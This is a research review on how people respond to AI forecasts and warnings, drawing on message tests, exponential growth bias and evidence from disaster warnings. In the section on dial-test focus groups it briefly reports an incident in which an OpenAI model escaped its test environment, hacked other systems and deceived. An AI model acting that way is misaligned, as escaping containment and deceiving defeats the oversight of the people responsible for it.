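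A short text seems to be enough to change some answers, so brevity can't be the whole explanation for Menon and Zhang's result. People mostly changed their minds about what they had just read about. Catastrophe headlines changed ratings of catastrophe, and forecasts of job loss changed concern about unemployment, but the forecast year had no detectable effect.

### Which warnings people say would move them

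In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

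Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk had the lowest average score. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate highly, but it measures only relative appeal. The ranking could look the same whether the jobs messages would persuade 3% of people to sign a petition and the existential risk messages 1%, or 60% and 20%. The test had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show that any of them persuaded anyone.

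Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could greatly lower a theme's score. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist. Without that message, people would have picked the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. A different message about existential risk might do much better than the three tested.

The researchers come from campaigning, communications and policy organizations, and they want the public to press for AI regulation. Their proposed explanations are that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

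Their focus groups complicate the success of the jobs messages. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A warning about jobs might therefore lead people to retrain without leading many of them to contact Congress.

Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behavior. Battiston and colleagues offered their respondents real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. Of the people who signed, 52% chose a balanced petition, 36% a pessimistic one and 12% an optimistic one. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign any petition, even though the balanced statement increased demand for government action.

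### An hour with a speaker

The experiment that exposed people to the most material took place at a public event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

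*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point jump in the median makes the change sound bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported medians are midpoints of those ranges. The median would have jumped just as far if the share of people choosing 60% or more had risen from 48% to 52%. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

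People who knew less about the arguments beforehand tended to raise their estimates more. Among the 15 who said they had previously heard "a little" about them, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none a lower one, and their mean rose by 12 points. The mean rose by 10 points among those with moderate exposure and 3 among those with a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and the other eight didn't change theirs.

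The arguments may persuade people who are new to them, while everyone else has already taken them into account. That would encourage anyone who thinks the public simply hasn't heard the warnings. But the organizers asked about prior exposure only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand. This would produce some of the same pattern.

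The study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it. People who have just heard someone argue that AI could kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Forty of the 129 people who filled in the first survey have no matching second one, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Above all, the audience had chosen to spend an evening on this subject. Even before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the audience's median risk estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The event shows that some interested people will raise their estimates after an hour of discussion, but not how many uninterested people would.

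| Study | Dose | Audience | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | A short forecast with one date | 2,440 US adults | Random groups, with control | More concern overall, no clear effect of the date |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with opening lines | 10,800 adults, US and UK | Random groups, with control | Catastrophe seems more possible, present harms still lead |
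| Battiston and colleagues | Three paragraphs | 11,418 people in three countries | Random groups, with control | Pessimism raises demand for intervention by 6.7 points |
| Hou and colleagues | Excerpts from three articles | 97 US readers | Before and after | Dimmer view of AI's effect on society, no change on jobs |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages, four at a time | 1,063 US adults | Messages against each other | Jobs and children first, existential risk last |
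| Kestin and Soares | About an hour in person | 89 attendees at Harvard | Before and after | Mean risk estimate up by six points |

The studies with the largest doses also had the smallest samples and no untreated group, so the table is not good evidence that larger doses work better. In these studies, only Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, and they found little change. A fair test would randomly assign people from the same population to a paragraph, an article or an hour's discussion, and then use the same questions for everyone.

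The low rank of existential risk in the message test is also consistent with the Harvard result. Participants in the Harvard study judged how likely a catastrophe was, while the message test was about which subject would make people act. Someone who puts the risk at 70% may still find a message about her children's safety a better reason to write to her senator.

### The speaker and the date

Menon and Zhang's participants read dates attributed to unnamed experts. Outside experiments, people usually know who made a forecast, and that may change how they interpret it. A forecast of 2028 from the head of an AI company could sound like inside knowledge or a sales pitch. The same forecast from a university researcher might seem less self-interested but also less informed. To test this, researchers would have to vary both the speaker and the date in the same experiment, and nobody seems to have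 published such a study as of 2026.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the closest attempt, a series of focus groups held in the summer of 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

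For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the incident had a sizable persuasive effect and that future dangers no longer seemed implausible. If so, a real event may persuade people who would dismiss a forecast from the executives who build the technology.

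However, the comparison was poorly controlled. Different people took part in each round, and Engagious did not randomly assign them to a script. It also made other changes for the August script, acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with the better-received one that it is dehumanizing. The incident also replaced a warning with a story, so the test did not compare one speaker with another. Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which also suggests that support for regulation doesn't depend on believing the most alarming forecasts.

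A proper experiment would be simple but large. It could, for example, test whether changing the forecast date from 2028 to 2050 matters more when an AI executive gives the forecast than when an academic does. To detect a difference of five percentage points reliably, researchers would need about 12,500 people, somewhat more than Battiston and colleagues recruited in three countries. They would also have to ask whether people believed the date, to distinguish those who reject the forecast from those who accept it and are not worried.

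Replacing the single year with a spread of probabilities would be just as useful. Menon and Zhang gave each group one date, so we can't tell from their results how people would react to "a 10% chance by 2028 and an even chance by 2035," which is closer to what forecasters believe. A simpler experiment could build on the LEAP survey. The Forecasting Research Institute found in that survey that the public's median date for one software milestone was seven years later than the experts'. Researchers could show the experts' answer to half of a new sample and measure how much of that gap closes.

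Menon and Zhang's experiment is also more than two and a half years old. Their readers had not seen AI win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad or take over much of programming, and people might find a near date easier to believe now. It is unclear how long any of these effects last, because Menon and Zhang could not track individuals over time, and people at Harvard answered the second survey right after the event.

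*Anticipating AI*, a registered trial, concerns beliefs about technological progress and people's decisions about learning. A change in what someone chooses to study would be better evidence that they took a forecast seriously than a higher score on a worry scale. The researchers are keeping the design private until the trial is complete so that participants can't find out what it is testing.

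## Laboratory research on growth, uncertainty and distant events

Someone who trusts a forecaster completely can still misjudge how fast a trend is growing, misread how sure the forecaster is, or assume that the consequences will come late and fall on other people. Psychologists studied these errors long before pollsters asked the public about human-level AI, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

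### Quantities that keep doubling

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps multiplying by a fixed factor. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiment in 1975. They showed people a pollution index that had climbed over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate intuitively what it would be five years later. Each figure is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the index would pass 20,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

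The participants expected growth, but at far too low a rate. Wagenaar and Timmers give a formula for this in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). If a quantity grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people answer as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people treat a doubling as a rise of about 15%, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15. Showing them more of the series did not help.

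The same error would badly distort a forecast of AI's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. In April 2026 the best 80% time horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubles every four months. After two years it would reach 96 hours, but someone who saw the first increase of 1.5 hours and added the same amount every four months would forecast only 10.5 hours.

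| Months from the start | Doubling every four months | Adding 1.5 hours every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 4 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 8 | 6 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 12 | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| 16 | 24 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 20 | 48 hours | 9 hours |
| 24 | 96 hours | 10.5 hours |

The two forecasts match after four months, but after two years one is nine times the other. Someone who treated each doubling as a 15% rise would expect only about 3.4 hours by then.

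The result also depends on the assumed pace. In January 2026, METR estimated that 50% time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023 and every 196.5 days since 2019. If 80% horizons grow at the same rates, a 1.5-hour horizon would grow in two years to about 71 hours at the faster rate and 20 hours at the slower one, which is still almost twice the straight-line answer.

People who misjudge exponential growth rarely notice their mistake. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, an experiment that rewarded accuracy, found that participants strongly overestimated how accurate their answers were. A calculator does not help someone who has misunderstood what kind of growth is involved, because it only corrects arithmetic.

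### What corrected the error

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans, run in the second half of March 2020 as coronavirus cases in the United States were multiplying. In the first, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had treated exponential growth as roughly linear rather than simply playing down the number of infections. Conservatives did this more than liberals.

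In the second experiment, a randomly chosen group first read three sentences saying that many people wrongly assume steady growth and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the true curve more closely than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more strongly.

In the third experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Those who first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days gave final estimates 173% higher than those who went straight to the final figure. They also showed more support for distancing and a lockdown. Earlier studies had mostly found the bias hard to correct, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to learn this time because the epidemic was in the news and threatened them personally.

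In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the third experiment with 124 German students that November. The students learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on March 22 and 50,000 three days later, and estimated the total for April 9. Making the estimate in steps raised the average by 142%. It also increased approval of limits on contact between people, but had no clear effect on approval of closing restaurants, requiring masks or moving part of schooling online. With about 60 students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed small effects.

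They also found that about 10–15% of the American respondents in the original data seem to have answered without reading properly. Careless answers to a question like this are usually far too high, which makes the 173% figure less trustworthy, although the students' result suggests the effect is real.

The way a forecaster expresses growth also affects how much people underestimate it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described a disease that would spread from 974 cases to about a million in 30 days. Some people read that cases grew by 26% a day, and 90% of them underestimated the total, with a median answer of 15,000. Others read that cases doubled every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate. In that group, 67% still underestimated the total, with a median answer of 256,000. For AI, this favors "doubles every four months" over "grows 19% a month."

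Charts with a logarithmic scale can also help. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione and colleagues tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves. A logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, turns a doubling trend into a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people during the pandemic, participants underestimated growth most on ordinary scales, while some predictions from logarithmic charts were close to the correct value.

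A less obvious remedy is to present growth as a shrinking quantity. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people did considerably better with a shrinking series than with a growing one. A forecaster could say that a working year of 2,000 hours now equals about 1,300 tasks of the longest kind AI can usually finish, and that after six doublings of that task length it would equal 21. It is unclear whether this would mean anything to a listener.

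People who underestimate growth also underestimate the effect of slowing it. When Schonger and Sele asked how many cases the country would avoid if the doubling time rose from three days to eight, the true answer was about 984,000 and the median guess was 82,000. Their earlier *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that roughly 70% of people gave a figure smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts, so growth bias alone doesn't explain the error. In the time-horizon example, if the doubling time were seven months instead of four, the horizon after two years would be 16 hours instead of 96. Many people who support slowing AI down may not realize how much a modest slowdown would change.

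### When a straight line is the better guess

The German students' task had a mathematically correct answer of 1.6 million infections. The actual American count on April 9, 2020 was about 460,000, partly because people had started staying at home. A student who guessed 500,000 would have counted as badly biased while being nearly right about the epidemic. (The first experiment by Lammers and colleagues escapes this objection because they compared people's estimates with real case counts.)

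Most things that grow exponentially eventually stop. Schonger and Sele acknowledge that a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling, may describe such growth better over the long run. So experience can make it sensible to expect a slowdown. The two curves are also hard to tell apart in early data. If the time horizon had a ceiling of 100 hours, it would grow from 1.5 hours to about 11 in the first year, compared with 12 if it had no ceiling. METR's error bars are much wider than that difference. By the end of the second year, the time horizon would be 49 hours with the ceiling and 96 without it.

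There are reasons to expect AI progress to slow. Recent progress was fast partly because companies spent much more on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Once this takes up a large share of their computing budget, they can't keep multiplying it. Past doublings may also have differed in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the easier increase could overestimate future progress.

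However, Fithian finds a fairly regular relationship above 30 minutes, and the best models passed that mark some time ago with no slowdown in progress. AI's contribution to research could also speed up progress.

People who understand exponential growth still face this uncertainty. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and she went higher in case progress had sped up. She soon decided that the forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than double that of a model released two and a half months earlier. She had done the arithmetic correctly but guessed too low a growth rate. Members of the public who expect slower progress may also be making a judgment about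 the trend, and teaching them about doubling would not change that judgment.

### Probably, possibly and a range of years

Forecasters often express their confidence in words. Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would "probably" arrive in 2027, and a reader could take that word to mean any probability from 55% to 95%.

The best evidence on how people read words such as "likely" comes from climate science, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives them fixed meanings. In the report that psychologists first tested, "likely" meant a probability above 66% and "very likely" one above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, had 223 volunteers read sentences from the report and say what probabilities they thought were intended. The volunteers'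 answers were too close to 50%. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the scientists intended, and "very unlikely" a higher one. They also disagreed widely with each other, and their readings varied with their politics and their views on climate change.

Budescu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 24 countries in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Some participants could look up the definitions in a table, while others saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)." The second group's answers were closer to the intended meaning. AI forecasters have no agreed table of definitions, so they have even more reason to give numbers.

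"Can" and "could" cause a different misunderstanding. In *Can > will* (2013), Teigen and Filkuková found that speakers use "can" for outcomes at the extreme end of a range, while listeners consider them fairly probable. Listeners who hear "AGI could come by 2028" may therefore take 2028 as the expected date, even when the forecaster gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by then.

Forecasters may avoid giving ranges because they fear looking ignorant. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 participants. People read short texts about figures such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some texts gave only the figure, some added a numerical range, and others said in words that the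 true number might be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. Vague verbal caveats reduced trust more. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website rather than in an artificial survey.

These were estimates of existing facts, though, and the ranges were narrow. If a forecaster gives a 90% range of 2027 to 2070 for human-level AI, people might conclude that the forecaster has no idea. Howe and colleagues studied actual predictions in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019). Americans who read a forecast of sea-level rise trusted the scientists more when it included both a best and a worst case. The benefit disappeared when they also read that storm surges made the full effects impossible to predict. An AI forecaster who gives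 a range and then says that nobody can really know may lose much of the trust gained by giving the range, even though both statements are honest.

Disagreement between experts seems to be worse for trust than one expert's range. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Gustafson and Rice reviewed the experiments and found that expert disagreement tended to have negative effects, while technical uncertainty, such as an error range, had neutral or positive ones. The public mostly encounters uncertainty about human-level AI as disagreement, with one expert predicting it in two years and another in 2050. A forecaster who adds a range to her own date doesn't resolve that disagreement.

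### Later, and to somebody else

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. Distance here includes time, space, social difference and improbability. In an early experiment, people described activities they would do either tomorrow or next year. They more often described next year's activities by their purpose, such as broadening one's horizons by reading, and tomorrow's by the practical steps, such as turning pages. If the theory is right, a warning about 2050 would make people think of "the future of work," while one about next year would make them think of their own job and rent.

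Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (2015) and found a reliable, medium-sized effect. But journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates the average effect in such reviews. When Maier and colleagues corrected for this bias in *Publication Bias in Research on Construal Level Theory* (2022), the effect shrank considerably.

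Some well-known results have also failed to replicate. For example, an earlier finding was that people judge immoral acts more harshly when they imagine them in the distant future, but Žeželj and Jokić (2014) ran four large replication studies and found no systematic effect of distance in time.

Climate campaigners adopted construal level theory and tried to make warming feel near. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute argue in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) that most people already see climate change as happening here and now, and that there is no conclusive evidence that making it feel closer leads people to do more about it. Menon and Zhang drew on the same theory for their AI experiment, and nearer dates did not make their readers more worried. The theory is therefore a weak basis for advising forecasters to stress early dates.

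People might also accept a date but expect the harm to fall on others. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein had 258 college students compare their chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to have good experiences, such as liking their first job, and less likely to have bad ones, such as a heart attack. Because not everyone can be safer than average, Weinstein concluded that the group was too optimistic overall.

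Harris and Hahn (2011) objected in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note* that unbiased people could look unrealistically optimistic when the bad event is rare. Suppose that in a firm of 1,000 people, 100 have an 82% chance of losing their jobs to AI and the other 900 have a 2% chance. The average risk is 10%. If employees know which group they are in, 900 of them will correctly say that their risk is below average, and the firm will look too optimistic even though none of them is biased.

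Researchers later tested whether people resist bad news about themselves. For *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Sharot and colleagues had 19 volunteers estimate their risk of 80 misfortunes, told them how common each was, and asked again. They reported that the volunteers changed their estimates more when the news was good. But in *Optimism where there is none* (2022), Burton and colleagues found the same pattern for neutral events, which suggests that the method produces at least some of the effect.

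Researchers could test whether optimism bias explains why Americans are calmer about their own jobs. They could ask a large sample of workers for the probability that they will lose their job to AI within five years, then count how many do. If the average answer is 4% and 10% lose their jobs to AI, the group was too optimistic, even if some workers faced much more risk than others. Optimism about oneself compared with others could hardly explain doubts about extinction, because extinction would kill everyone.

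### Direct tests with AI forecasts

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment testing whether teaching people about AI's doubling times changes their forecasts. The closest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, in which the public's median forecast for when AI would be able to do eight-hour software tasks was 2037.

Exponential growth bias alone probably doesn't explain an answer that late. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, someone who treated every four-month doubling as a 15% rise would still reach eight hours in the spring of 2030. If the doubling took seven months, they would reach it in 2033. Either the public's bias is stronger than Wagenaar and Sagaria measured, or most respondents didn't have this trend in mind or didn't expect it to last.

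An experiment modeled on the work of Lammers and colleagues could separate these explanations. One random group would see only the current time horizon, a second would also see how fast it had been doubling, and a third would work out each doubling in turn. Everyone would then forecast the horizon two years ahead and say how long they expected the trend to continue. If the third group's forecasts were much higher than the second's, people had been miscalculating the growth. If both groups gave similarly low forecasts and expected the trend to stop soon, correcting their arithmetic would not resolve the disagreement, because it would be about AI.

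## How people respond to warnings of natural disasters

Survey experiments record how people answer questions a few minutes after reading a text. Disaster researchers study people who received a real warning and then had to decide whether to leave home. They have found many ways a warning can fail even when people hear it and do not think it is foolish.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

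*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) is a widely used review of research on how people respond to emergency warnings. Drawing on more than 200 studies, Mileti and Sorensen found for the US government that the response depends partly on the warning, including its source, consistency and accuracy, and partly on the people who receive it, including their age and past experience.

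Researchers usually describe the response as a sequence of steps. Suppose a woman in a coastal town hears a siren. She has to understand that it means a tsunami and not a fire, believe that whoever set it off had good reason, and then judge that the water could reach her street and not just the harbor. She will probably check with other people, perhaps by phoning her sister or seeing whether the neighbors are leaving, before she puts the children in the car.

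If 80% of the people who reach each of these six steps (hearing the warning, understanding it, believing it, judging that it applies to them, checking it and acting) go on to complete it, only about 26% evacuate, because 0.8⁶ is about 0.26. The 80% is invented, and real people go back and forth between the steps. But the example shows that most people can stay put without any single step going badly wrong, and that a low evacuation rate alone can't show where people dropped out.

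After receiving a warning, people check it and think it over, which researchers call "milling." According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), people mill whatever the hazard, the warning technology or the source, so most delay before they act. They often delay further to gather their families and pack.

Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, add that people react to what they see and feel, such as shaking ground or a neighbor loading a car. People have to notice and interpret these cues, just as they do an official message. Their decision then depends on what they think of the threat, the available ways to protect themselves, and the people and institutions involved. Someone can be convinced that a flood is coming and still stay because she expects the road to be jammed. Someone else may decide to leave but be unable to because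 she has no car.

### Japan in 2011

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011, Japan's Cabinet Office surveyed 11,400 residents of 27 municipalities on the affected coast for *東日本大震災時の地震・津波避難に関する住民アンケート調査* (2012). Only 61% had seen or heard the official major tsunami warning before the wave arrived, yet 79% had evacuated by that evening. The most common reason for leaving, which 46% of evacuees gave, was the shaking itself. The warning moved 28%, and people nearby who urged them to go moved 27%. (Evacuees could give several reasons.)

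Even those who received the warning were mostly unsure. A little over 30% of them thought a tsunami would definitely come, and just under 40% thought a large one might. People became more certain as they heard about the tsunami from more of those around them, as expected from the research on milling. Belief also affected how quickly people left. Among evacuees who were certain of a tsunami as soon as the ground shook, 33% set off within five minutes of the shaking stopping, compared with 13% of those who had hardly thought about one. Before the wave came, about half of the respondents went to check on someone or pick someone up.

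Japan had a false alarm in February 2010, when the Meteorological Agency forecast tsunami waves of up to three meters after an earthquake in Chile, but the highest was a little over one meter. Of the people who stayed put during the 2011 tsunami, 13% said one reason was that earlier major warnings had not brought a serious tsunami, and 22% said one reason was that earlier earthquakes had not brought one. But 46% said they were already on high ground or far from the water.

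Since only 14% of the respondents had chosen to stay, those who cited earlier warnings were fewer than 2% of the whole sample. But the survey could not include the more than 18,000 people who died or went missing in the disaster. People who stayed because of an old false alarm were presumably more likely to be among them, so the survey overstates how many people fled and probably understates the harm from past warnings.

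People may not evacuate after a tsunami warning if they have no idea that a tsunami is possible. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) summarizes another survey, conducted after a large earthquake in the Sea of Japan in 1983. About half of the respondents in the city of Noshiro received a tsunami warning, but fewer than 4% evacuated. About 8% checked conditions outside, for instance by going to look at the sea. About 40% of those who received the warning did not expect a tsunami, and the most common reason they gave was that the idea had never occurred to them.

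### The island of Simeulue

The Indonesian island of Simeulue is close to the center of the earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues report in *Smong* that waves of more than ten meters reached Langi, in the north, less than ten minutes after the shaking stopped. That tsunami and another in March 2005 killed seven people on the whole island. Islanders had passed down stories of a huge tsunami in 1907, with the advice to run to the hills after any strong shaking that lasted about a minute. Every survivor the researchers interviewed knew these stories.

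The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2024) says that the islanders follow this advice and go uphill after a large earthquake every two or three years, usually with no tsunami afterwards. At that rate, they would have evacuated about 30 to 50 times from 1907 to 2004 for a single great wave. When a visitor asked villagers in Langi why they kept evacuating, they said they regarded every earthquake as a chance to practice.

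Hiroaki Yoshii, a Japanese disaster researcher, calculated in *東日本大震災時の津波避難行動* how much time a habit of evacuating takes. A person on a coast with one great tsunami a century might have to evacuate 10 to 20 times to survive it. If each needless evacuation takes about ten minutes, the total is at most 200 minutes, which is well worth it to survive.

Simeulue had advantages besides its stories. The Taipei Times (2005) pointed out that the island's hills are close to the shore, whereas people on broad coastal plains elsewhere had few places to run. The islanders also treated the earthquake itself as the warning, so they didn't need an official to tell them when to go, and nobody had given a false alarm if no tsunami followed.

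### The Pacific warnings of July 2025

In July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. In the nearby town of Severo-Kurilsk, 2,700 people moved to higher ground. Waves of up to five meters flooded the port but killed nobody, according to *A unified oceanic commitment to tsunami preparedness* by UNDRR, the United Nations' disaster agency. Chile evacuated hundreds of thousands of coastal residents (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2025). Ten countries reported evacuations to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (*29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami*, 2025).

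It is hard to say how many people in Japan evacuated after the 2025 Kamchatka earthquake. The authorities told 1.9 million people to leave, and the full headline of Kim's news report *Tsunami Warning Across Japan* (2025) gave that figure as the number who had evacuated. Officials counted 38,811 people in shelters that afternoon, according to the Cabinet Office's *カムチャツカ半島東方沖を震源とする地震に伴う津波における避難手段・緊急避難場所の課題と対策の方向性* (2025), but others had gone to hills, relatives' homes or upper floors. When the Cabinet Office later surveyed 4,300 people in four regions, 23.5% said they had evacuated.

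According to the survey plan, e-Stat's *カムチャツカ半島付近の地震に伴う津波に関する住民調査*, all of these respondents were supposed to have been inside the flood zone on official hazard maps. The fact that three-quarters of them stayed there is weaker evidence of widespread disbelief than it seems, because the maps show the worst tsunami that experts consider possible. When the forecast is for waves of up to three meters, as it was that day, official guidance limits the evacuation order to places that such a wave would flood because seawalls are low or missing. The Cabinet Office quotes this guidance and reports the survey in *カムチャツカ半島東方沖を震源とする地震に伴う津波における避難手段・緊急避難場所の課題に対する対策* (2025).

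Miyagi Prefecture's survey of 4,183 app users, *津波避難行動と防災意識に関するアンケート調査結果* (2025), suggests that many people stayed where they were because they had concluded that the tsunami warning did not apply to them. On hearing the warning, 78% of respondents believed that a tsunami was coming, but only 25.5% evacuated. Of those who stayed, 61.5% said that the evacuation order did not cover them. This group made up 46% of all respondents, and without them the evacuation rate would be about 47%. That estimate is a little too high, since some people who evacuated may not have been covered either.

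They may well have been right. The highest wave in Japan was 1.4 meters, and officials received no reports of damaged homes. Evacuating was risky on a day when temperatures reached 35°C in places, and twelve people got heatstroke. The tsunami warning stayed in force for up to eleven hours. Ten false alarms of that length would take up more than a hundred hours of a resident's time, so Yoshii's argument that evacuating is a small sacrifice holds only for tsunamis that arrive within minutes.

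Most people in Japan felt little or no shaking that day, so they had to rely on what the authorities told them. *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking* (Hasegawa and Takabatake, 2026) found that 81% of evacuees in the city of Shingu, 2,800 kilometers from the earthquake, left because of official information. Of the residents who thought they were in the flood zone, 31% evacuated, compared with 11% of those who thought they were outside it. Many evacuees later went home on their own judgment, most often because they thought the tsunami would no longer come.

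Optimism also played a part. For *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, Ohtomo and Kimura surveyed 1,155 people who had been within four kilometers of the coast. During the tsunami warning, 17% evacuated, 41% deliberately stayed where they were, and 41% took no action. Those who took no action often said it would probably be fine this time. Unlike earlier researchers, Ohtomo and Kimura found no link between what people did and what others around them did.

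### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Less than a year later, on April 20, 2026, northern Japan had another false alarm when the authorities warned of waves of up to three meters after an earthquake off Iwate and no high tsunami came. *令和８年４月20日に発生した岩手県三陸沖を震源とする地震に関する住民調査について* (2026), a Cabinet Office survey of residents the next month, found that of 464 people who had been in a mapped flood zone, 86% had received the warning and 26% had evacuated. The warning reached a much larger share of people than in 2011, but a far smaller share evacuated.

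Afterwards, 76% thought the overestimate was unavoidable, and only 19% thought the information was inaccurate. When the Cabinet Office asked about the next warning, 68% agreed that they should evacuate and 20% said they would not want to. But 34% agreed with a statement that they did not want to evacuate because the waves were only a few tens of centimeters high every time. Between a fifth and a third of respondents seem to be tiring of the warnings. The 68% were also only stating an intention, and far fewer had left home in April.

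About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are not followed by a tornado, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with higher and lower rates of these false alarms, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and allowing for differences such as tornado strength. Tornadoes killed more people where the recent false-alarm rate had been higher. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate, roughly a typical difference between areas, went with 12–29% more expected deaths.

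That is strong evidence that false alarms are dangerous, though it shows only where people died, not what they did. In four surveys of 4,162 people in total, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) asked residents of the southeastern states what they did when a warning came. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter. Residents' guesses at the rate were unrelated to the true figure and generally too low. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely, not less, to take shelter.

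People would not learn the rate of false warnings from their own experience. Suppose that a tornado, when one does come, hits one in 200 of the homes that were warned. In a county where 60% of warnings are false, a household escapes damage after 99.8% of warnings. Where 90% are false, it escapes after 99.95%, a difference too small for the household to notice.

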